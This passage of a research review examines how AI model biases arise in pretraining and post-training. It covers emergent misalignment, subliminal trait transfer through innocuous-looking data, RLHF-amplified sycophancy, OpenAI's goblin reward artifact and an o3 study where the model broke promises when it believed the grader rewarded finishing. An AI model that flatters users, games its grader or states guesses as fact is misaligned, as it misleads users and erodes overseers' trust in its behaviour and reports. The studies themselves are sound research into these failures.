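In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. After training on bad advice about cars, for instance, the model suggested robbing a bank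 to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

#### Why it spreads

One explanation is that the model already contains a malicious character and the training makes it more active. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises this view, known as the persona selection model, in which a network learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Secretly sabotaging code is out of character for a helpful adviser but typical of a villain. Training that makes the villain more probable would therefore lead the model to write flawed code and also change its answers to everything else.

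Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the network's internal values into 2.1 million features, then tested the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. Ten strongly influenced misalignment. Strengthening the most important one, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it improved the models trained on bad advice. Some reasoning models that had been rewarded for wrong answers wrote about having a "bad boy persona" in their working notes. Those rewards were only scores for each answer, which contain much less information than written examples, so the effect suggests that the model already had the character to draw on.

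Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified a small group of internal directions in a model of 14 billion weights before any harmful fine-tuning, then blocked them throughout the fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking randomly chosen directions had no effect. Adding the same directions to the untouched model raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not show that broad misalignment could be prevented while the model still learned that behaviour. Nadaf started from a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment also did not show whether the persona came from pretraining.

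Adding ordinary or good examples can reduce emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad data, but the effect varies. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on three kinds of bad advice, mixed with ordinary chat data. Only one of the six combinations produced much emergent misalignment (18%), and the paper concluded that the chat data had suppressed it. Wang and colleagues reversed the damage from training on insecure code with 200 good examples. They also found that text written by people caused much less emergent misalignment than their synthetic advice did. Good examples seem to offer less protection when they are added in pretraining, as Tice and colleagues could not prevent emergent misalignment with their stories about well-behaved AI.

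The effect of fine-tuning depends on the starting model, even when the data look harmless. According to *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions, made Qwen2.5 much less safe but caused no obvious decline in Llama 3's safety.

### A trait hidden in numbers

Someone who reads the training data can spot bad advice, but in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the data appear to contain nothing relevant. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student became much more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

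Abilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model was trained to count letters, and a student model was then trained only on the teacher's answers to general instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by up to 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model scored 9.5% after training on its teacher's answers, about the same as a control (9.3%), although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

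#### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained this dependence with a theorem about a single small training step. A toy model with two weights shows the idea. Its output is the first weight times one input plus the second weight times another. Teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1), and learning to love owls moves the teacher to (1.1, 1.2). Now take an input that has nothing to do with owls, (3, 1). The teacher's output is 3 × 1.1 + 1 × 1.2 = 4.5, and the student's is 4. To close the gap of 0.5, training changes each of the student's weights in proportion to the gap and to the matching input. With a learning rate of 0.02, the change is

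0.02 × 0.5 × (3, 1) = (0.03, 0.01).

Both weights rise, as the teacher's did. In general, if Δ is the teacher's change in weights and J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is then

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is a square and so can't be negative. Whatever the input, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to it.

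A student that starts from (2, 1) outputs 7 for the same input. Training has to lower its output, so both weights fall, whereas the teacher's weights rose. The gap between the two models mostly reflects their different starting points and contains little usable information about owls.

An experiment with images of handwritten digits in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) comes close to this theory. The teacher learns to recognise digits but also has extra outputs that nobody trains. A student with the same starting weights sees only random noise and learns to copy those extra outputs. It picks up some ability to recognise digits without ever seeing a digit or a label. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because it covers only the first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may stop following the teacher once the teacher has moved far from the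 shared starting point.

#### How general the effect is

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf in up to 97.9% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in about 1% under another.

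Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw the effect only with LoRA. They found that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift from the teacher's numbers. Another model represents the animal by a different direction, so training on the same numbers doesn't teach it to love that animal.

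Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect without LoRA, in a small Pythia model. They also tested whether shared starting weights or shared pretraining data matter, using pairs of base models that had one, both or neither in common. In the Pythia pairs, different data meant the same corpus in a different order, and in the OLMo pairs it meant a different corpus. The table shows the median rise in the student's preference for the teacher's animal, in percentage points, among students that beat every control.

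| What teacher and student shared | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Both (the same base model) | 35.3 | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one. The Pythia results also show a large interaction of the kind Lewontin described. Compared with sharing neither, sharing only the starting weights adds 5.2 points and sharing only the data order adds 1.1. If these effects added up, sharing both would give 7.1 points instead of 35.3. The true gap is probably larger, because nearly all same-model students beat every control, while the other rows include only the most successful minority.

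Like the mortar and bricks in Lewontin's example, the numbers and the weights produce the owl preference together, because the same list of numbers that changes one network has almost no effect on another. Those weights depend on earlier training data as well as their random starting values. In Pythia, students responded only weakly to teachers until late in pretraining, so the earlier data had helped make them receptive.

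Similarity between the models mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, a common technique in post-training. Preferences then passed between most pairs of different models that Tang and colleagues tried, partly because the teacher's probabilities include one for the animal's name even when the name isn't in the text.

### What developers can predict

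Filtering works best when a small, recognisable set of documents contains what developers want to remove. Stereotypes are spread through the whole corpus, which may be why the 25 data recipes that Yahia and colleagues compared changed stereotype scores by only a few points. Filters that screen text by its meaning also can't catch a preference that a model picks up from numbers in its training data.

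The spread of bad behaviour is more regular than its discovery suggested. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice or flattery in one subject and measured the same behaviour in others. They converted each rate to a probit, the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale, the rate outside the training subject followed a straight line:

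probit(rate elsewhere) = α + β × probit(rate in the training subject).

With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 16% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate were 84%, the home repair rate would be 31%.

For each pair of subjects, the five models fell roughly on the same line, even though one of them, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer. Lines fitted to four models predicted the fifth very well for flattery (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) but less well for unsafe advice (0.67). Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice but not for flattery.

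Developers can use such a line to predict a behaviour only after they have measured that behaviour in other models, so they first have to know which behaviour to look for. In subliminal learning, a student model can even pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports. Developers also cannot judge each dataset separately, because Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that examples with little effect on their own could implant a hidden behaviour once clean examples of the same kind were added.

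Later training can also reduce the benefits of careful data selection, even when the new data is safe. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained without any of the images a filter had flagged still produced unsafe pictures. Fine-tuning them on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe pictures in every version tested. Developers who filter pretraining data therefore still have to test the model again after each later stage.

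## How do human feedback and developers' incentives add biases of their own?

Human feedback adds a bias when the people or software scoring a model's answers reward something other than quality. Training can then turn a slight preference in the scoring into something the model does often. Developers contribute by choosing which scores to train on and which version to release.

Three incentives are easy to confuse. Raters may pick the answer that is more pleasant to read. The training signal, which is the score that training pushes the model to raise, may go up for things that no rater cares about. The company gains when people use its chatbot more and when the model does well on published tests.

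### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Developers usually turn ratings into rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets it out, if answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The predicted chance that raters prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and an advantage of 0.2 gives 55%. To train a reward model, developers show it many pairs of answers with the raters' choices and adjust it until its rewards predict those choices as well as possible. If raters choose answers containing a certain phrase over equally good answers without it 55% of the time, the model learns to add about 0.2 to the reward for answers containing the phrase.

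Training on these rewards ideally produces the result already used for Resnik's nurses, which *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives in the same form, with β as the strength of the penalty for changing the model:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β).

Suppose the phrase appears in 1% of the old model's answers and β is 0.05. Its advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 54.6, and its new probability is

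(0.01 × 54.6) / (0.01 × 54.6 + 0.99) = 0.36.

The phrase now appears in 36% of answers, although raters only slightly preferred it. The figure would be 7% with β at 0.1 and over 99% with β at 0.02. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the example shows why the size of a bias in the ratings is a poor guide to its size in the model.

Average reward can also be a poor guide to which traits become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that under this formula a trait becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(reward/β) is higher among answers with the trait than among those without it. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. Nine in ten of the flattering answers get a reward of −0.1, one in ten gets 0.5, and all the plain answers get 0. The average reward is therefore slightly lower for flattery. With β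 = 1, flattery becomes slightly rarer, but with β = 0.1 the few high rewards dominate the average of e^(reward/β), and flattery rises from 50% to 94% of answers.

### Where the goblins came from

The spread of goblin references in ChatGPT's answers shows how a training signal can reward something nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes the company's investigation. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to check for the word "goblin" too. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

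This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when the creatures became even more common. Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others.

The system prompt could explain some of the difference, but mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward was higher on average for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers without them.

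OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which a rewarded answer contains the tic, the model then produces the tic more often, and developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for later training. A search of the example answers for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

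OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction never to mention such animals unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

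OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures had risen, were concentrated in the Nerdy personality and received higher rewards. Mentions also rose in parallel without the Nerdy prompt, and the creatures appeared in later training data. OpenAI inferred that the reward caused the habit and that reused answers helped spread it. The account is convincing, but OpenAI does not report training a model without the reward or without the reused answers, so the contribution of each is unknown. The drop in mentions after Nerdy was retired doesn't show how much each contributed either, because removing a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

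### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

People often like being agreed with. Early evidence that this affects training comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, and calculated which features predicted the human raters' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

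Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the correction usually scored higher, but the flattering answer still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Part of the 95% therefore probably reflects a preference for fuller answers over brief ones.

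Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy increased during that training. But picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from a related model reduced two forms.

The best-known failure came on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

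OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the update's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

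It is clearer why OpenAI launched the update than what in training caused the sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users.

All three incentives are visible in this case. Users had reason to reward answers they enjoyed, the new training signal gave those ratings more influence over the weights, and OpenAI relied on the model's popularity when deciding to release it. This isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users. Its published rules discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days. But a company that judges an update by whether people like it at first will find it hard to notice harmful behaviour that people enjoy.

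### How much flattery comes from preference training?

After cases like this, many researchers blamed preference training for sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that view by measuring sycophancy after every main training stage of three small open models. The first test counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The second counted how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third scored the model's personal advice on validating the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting doubtful premises. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

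| Test | Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
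| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increases on personal advice came earlier, between the base model and the end of training on example answers. In Olmo 3, the final stage of reinforcement learning raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points, far more than preference training did.

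Despite these results, raters may still have shaped the flattery indirectly, because many of the example answers came from other AI models that had been through preference training. Goblins reached GPT-5.5 in a similar way, through reused answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this indirect influence. Their three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and may not represent commercial ones.

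They also searched the training data for the source of the flattery. In each of the three models, they found an internal direction that separated agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model were collections of example answers. There were also between 7 and 43 example answers for every preference example. However, a high score shows only that the model represents a text similarly to flattery, and the researchers did not retrain a model without the suspect datasets.

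Shapira and colleagues help explain why preference training had such uneven effects. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. Picking the best-scoring of several responses then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. A reward model can therefore increase flattery on some subjects and reduce it on others, so the average over all subjects may hardly change.

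Preference training didn't change SmolLM3's score for opinions, perhaps because the model already agreed with the user 92% of the time and had little room to get worse. That can't explain the results of the first test, where scores were nearer the middle and preference training lowered two of the three.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep such agreement from rising above its level before training. They prove that this changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing the rise. But they did not train a model with the penalty, and the method needs a reliable detector of agreement. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the model will learn to exploit them.

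### Who does the rating

Ratings also depend on who gives them and what the developers ask. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three well-known datasets of human preferences. An AI judge assessed how far each answer went along with the user's claims and whether those claims deserved agreement. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

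| Dataset | Raters | All claims | False claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if the request were their own | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website that compares models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, recruited to represent diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, the most common result was a tie, and much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with true claims. The large figure for Chatbot Arena is more worrying because the user was wrong in those cases. The sets also contain different conversations and answers from different models, so the raters may not fully explain the gaps between them.

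One possible reason is that people reward answers that match their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery will be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this, since its visitors judge replies to their own messages. But the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF were also supposed to take the user's point of view, and they showed a much smaller preference on the same type of claim. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by training models on both kinds of rating.

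Independent raters also make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers who had not written the questions, and who had no internet access, to choose between a flattering answer and a helpful correction. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more ratings from people who can't check the facts may therefore not remove the problem.

Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI judges that apply written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to encourage agreement, and asked Claude Opus to write criteria for each. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the researchers had not mentioned flattery in their request.

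The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using criteria that favoured either one of these qualities or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the qualities wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained to show the opposites. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 qualities and had grown throughout training. With 20 qualities picked at random, the differences went in both directions, so the problem lies in particular criteria rather than in AI judges in general.

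Some flattery comes from information about the user in the prompt rather than from feedback. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A company that adds a memory feature to make its chatbot more personal can therefore make it more sycophantic without further training.

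### Values that reward models inherit

Developers normally build a reward model by taking an existing language model and training it to score answers, so it can have preferences that no rater expressed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer.

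Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends" and "love", higher. Earlier work by the same researchers included two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preferences. The Llama version ranked "Freedom" first, and the Gemma version ranked "Love" first. But even the Llama-based models had more words about relationships (3.7 on average) than about achievement (2.3) in their top ten.

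The same difference appeared in the Llama and Gemma models before anyone had turned them into reward models, including the versions with only pretraining. To measure it, Christian and colleagues ran the formula for reward training backwards:

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant.

Researchers can compare any two models this way, as if one were the result of training the other. In this case they asked, in effect, what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. They also weighted each word by how likely the two models were to produce it, so that words neither model would produce didn't dominate the results. In all 21 pairings of different sizes, the reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the gap was generally wider for larger models.

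Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preferences and settings for both. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with a larger dataset, roughly 100,000 preferences removed most of the gap, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. A pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still showed a large gap, perhaps because their method deliberately preserved more of the original model.

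Like any comparison of base models, this experiment can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining text, although the paper's title mentions only pretraining. Because it relies on one-word answers, it also doesn't show how much the preference affects ordinary conversation. Still, a developer who downloads a model to build a judge of human preferences is also choosing some of the judge's values. Post-training can add national and political preferences as well.

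### Tests that reward guessing

Companies compete on published benchmarks, whose scoring rules can favour bad habits. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

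Some of these errors start in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has hardly seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the corpus is correct. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance.

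Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its scale might still rank an admission of uncertainty below a fair answer containing a falsehood. A developer whose model guesses will therefore outscore one whose otherwise identical model admits what it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect

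0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

points from answering, and would do better to say that it doesn't know. Answering pays only when the model's chance of being right is above 90%. School examinations have used similar penalties. Simply adding a new test for hallucinations would not be enough, in their view, as long as the best-known rankings continue to reward guessing.

The arithmetic is sound, but it supports the claim about developers only indirectly. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both scoring rules, and they note that human feedback has reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The benchmark incentive also differs from the one behind GPT-4o's flattery, because a company seeking high scores could end up with a model that presents guesses as fact even if its users would prefer an honest "I don't know".

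### Learning what the grader wants

With enough reinforcement learning, a model may start to act on what it has learned about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to detect because a model that does what the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as reward and intent agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what the model believed.

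Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI used checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that trained only for ability, with no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

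| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a weaker version of the trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over that of users or OpenAI's leadership, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

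The size of the effect varied between tests. All the tests involved coding, where o3 had received strong training pressure and often had clear clues about the scoring, so a chatbot giving personal advice might behave differently. Fine-tuning on either set of documents also made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, probably because both sets mentioned honesty so often. Comparing the two copies accounts for this side effect, since both received such documents.

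A second experiment suggests that rewarding cheating strengthens the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. More varied training tasks may not correct this, because a model that correctly predicts each grader's preference earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intended.

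## Are biases fixed in pretraining or added in post-training?

Both stages contribute. Pretraining seems to influence which biases a model is prone to and their direction, while post-training can strengthen or weaken them considerably. Researchers who compare patterns of bias across models tend to emphasise pretraining, whereas those who measure one bias before and after post-training often find large changes.

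### Cognitive biases before and after instruction tuning

Most people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Many of them also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although this is the same choice with both chances divided by four. Psychologists call this inconsistency the certainty effect.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested for the certainty effect in base models and in versions fine-tuned on example answers (instruction tuning). A model that picks the target option in 90% of questions designed to trigger the bias and 70% of neutral ones scores 0.20. Base GPT-3 scored 0.00, while a later version trained on instructions and human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning. The paper also tested belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument more readily when its conclusion is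 believable. On valid arguments, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after instruction tuning.

Two years after publishing this apparently strong evidence that post-training adds cognitive biases, three of the four researchers came to almost the opposite conclusion. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's original data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5's, Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each base model on each dataset with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases.

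They then treated each model's 32 scores as a position in space and calculated the distances between models. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average and those with different bases 1.33, a difference of 12%. When the researchers grouped the models by instruction data instead, the average distances were 1.24 within groups and 1.28 between them, a difference of 4%. The silhouette score, on which 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data.

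The base model therefore mattered more, but both scores are close to zero, so neither factor sorts the models into clearly separate groups. A finer comparison of individual scenarios gave scores of 0.066 and 0.034. Some of the remaining variation was due to chance. Three copies of OLMo trained on the same Tulu-2 data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place.

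The results also varied by bias. The table shows scores for three biases, each averaged over the three seeds. Positive scores indicate the usual human bias and negative scores the opposite.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Hindsight bias (seeing past events as predictable) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
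| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias and hindsight bias varied with the base model, whereas loss aversion varied with the instruction data. The general claim that cognitive biases come from pretraining leaves out this difference.

The belief bias scores also help to reconcile the two studies. Before instruction tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so neither showed much bias. Tuning then moved them in opposite directions, and swapping the data did not change either model's direction. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that later training brings out, though they inferred this from the tuned models and did not observe it directly. Still, the result is another interaction, in which tuning produces the visible bias and the base model determines its direction.

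It is less clear that pretraining text is responsible for the base model's share of the bias, because T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture. T5 uses one part of its network to read the input and another to write the output, while OLMo uses a single stack of layers for both. What the researchers call "pretraining" therefore includes both nature (architecture and size) and nurture (training text).

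They narrowed this gap by comparing six models that other people had built on Llama 2 and Mistral, which have about 7 billion weights each and much more similar architectures. The six models also grouped mainly by base model. However, the researchers had no control over how they were trained, and the two base models still started from different random weights.

The main experiment may also have underestimated the effect of instruction data. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, the small add-on described earlier, and reduced Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models' average scores correlated only moderately with those of the original, fully tuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

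### Political stances and the text behind them

If pretraining determines the direction of a bias, a model's political stances should resemble those in its training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested this prediction on three model families with openly available data. They used language models to label between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

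| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Olmo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

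Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere. The post-training data contained less political material, but what there was leaned further left.

Ceron and colleagues then scored each dataset on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. For example, 60 documents in favour and 40 against would give a score of (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. They scored the models on the same issues using 239 statements from European voting guides, asking about each statement 2,160 times across 72 versions of the prompt. The correlation between the data scores and the model scores averaged 0.88. For Olmo 3, it was already at least 0.91 in the base model and rose to 0.96 after training on example answers. The researchers concluded that most of the match between data and behaviour arises in pretraining.

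The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Each one rests on only eight points, and the one for Pythia (0.66) was not statistically significant. The four pretraining corpora also have nearly the same political profile, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Suppose a model correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus, which correlates at 0.96 with a second corpus. The model's correlation with the second corpus must then be at least

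0.92 × 0.96 − √[(1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)] = 0.77,

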